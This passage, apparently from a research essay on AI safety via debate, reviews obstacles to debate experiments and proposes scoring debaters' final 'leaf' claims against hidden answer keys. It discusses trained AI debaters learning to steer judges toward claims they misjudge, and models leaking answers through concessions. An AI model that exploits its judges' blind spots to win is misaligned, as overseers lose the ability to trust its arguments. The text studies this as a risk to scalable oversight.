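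Even answer keys for whole questions contain mistakes. The New York University researchers attributed 13 percent of the wrong verdicts in their debates at least partly to faulty questions. After reading their debaters' comments on another set of programming problems, Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between the instructions and the tests. The Anthropic update describes the shortage of suitable tasks and data as the biggest obstacle to better results.

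Another reason experiments use short debates is the computing and time that longer ones would take. Kenton and colleagues needed about five million calls to language models, although no debate was longer than three rounds. To train a debater, Arnesen and colleagues sampled two versions of each of its speeches and followed both to the end, so a debate in which it spoke twice had four endings. If it spoke eight times, there would be 256. Debates between people are also slow, and the New York University team of 19 took from February to August 2023 to complete 413 sessions.

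Structured debate is also hard to do well. Barnes and colleagues had to rewrite their rules several times because people evaded them. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so the 2023 debaters wrote only one argument each. Even experienced human debaters at New York University did not respond to each other in 21 percent of the debates that judges got wrong.

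The shared agenda of Anthropic and New York University deliberately imposes no structure on debate, to make it less brittle. An end-to-end score is the right measure of whether that kind of debate works, but it doesn't suit a proposal in which the whole verdict depends on one claim.

### Scoring the leaf directly

An experiment on single-step verifiability would need leaf claims whose answers the researchers know but withhold from the judges. If the researchers train debaters, they would also need to compute the reward without using those answers. The experiment should cover the kinds of leaf claim that behave differently in theory.

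| Kind of leaf | Example | How the researchers get the answer | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | This function returns 12 for this input | They run the program | The function and the input |
| Uncheckable fact | The same claim about a hidden function | They run the program | Only what the debaters say |
| Judgement call | Most readers would find this letter rude | They ask a large panel that has not seen the debate | The letter |
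| Forecast | The reservoir will be fuller in June than it is now | They wait until June | Past water levels |

The uncheckable facts serve as a control. As with the hidden coin, judges should be right half the time if true and false claims are equally common. If they do better, something about the debaters must be revealing the answer. This is a realistic worry because Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer. Any truth advantage that comes from such concessions could disappear once models are trained to argue for wrong answers without conceding.

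A panel can supply the answer key only for questions that informed opinion can settle. For a claim such as "this study is well designed", the researchers would need a later result, such as whether other laboratories could repeat the finding. The experiment would have to leave out claims that depend on contested values.

The judges would rule on leaves under two conditions. In the first, the researchers would draw leaves at random from debates between untrained debaters and give them to the judges with the relevant evidence, to measure how well people judge ordinary claims of each kind. In the second, they would train debaters to win before judges from the same pool, then collect the leaves at which those debaters finish. Different people from the pool should rule in each condition, so that nobody sees the same claim twice.

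Suppose judges are right on 95 percent of checkable claims drawn at random. If they are also right on 94 percent of the claims that trained debaters reach, the single-step verifiability assumption holds well. If the second figure is 60 percent, the debaters have learned where the judges go wrong. If both figures are 60 percent, the claims are too hard for these judges regardless of who chooses them, and splitting the claims further or providing better evidence might help.

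Trained debaters will write leaves that nobody anticipated, so the answer key has to cover them. Program traces make this easy because researchers can run the program and look up any intermediate value a debater mentions. They can poll a new panel about each new letter. For every debate, they should record whether the leaf favoured the right answer and whether the judge ruled on it correctly. This measures *q* and *a* separately and shows whether a wrong verdict came from an obfuscated argument or from the judge.

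The judging would be feasible. An experiment would need about 460 leaves to estimate an accuracy near 95 percent to within 2 percentage points. Testing three kinds of leaf with yes-or-no answers under two conditions would therefore take about 2,700 leaves. Having five people judge every leaf would reveal mistakes that they share, and at two minutes per judgment would take about 460 hours in total. Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judging for their study. Training the debaters would cost extra.

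For forecasts, the judges would state probabilities, and the researchers would score them with the logarithmic rule once the outcomes were known. The researchers could shorten the wait by choosing events only a few weeks away, as long as neither the debaters nor the judges could already have read about them.
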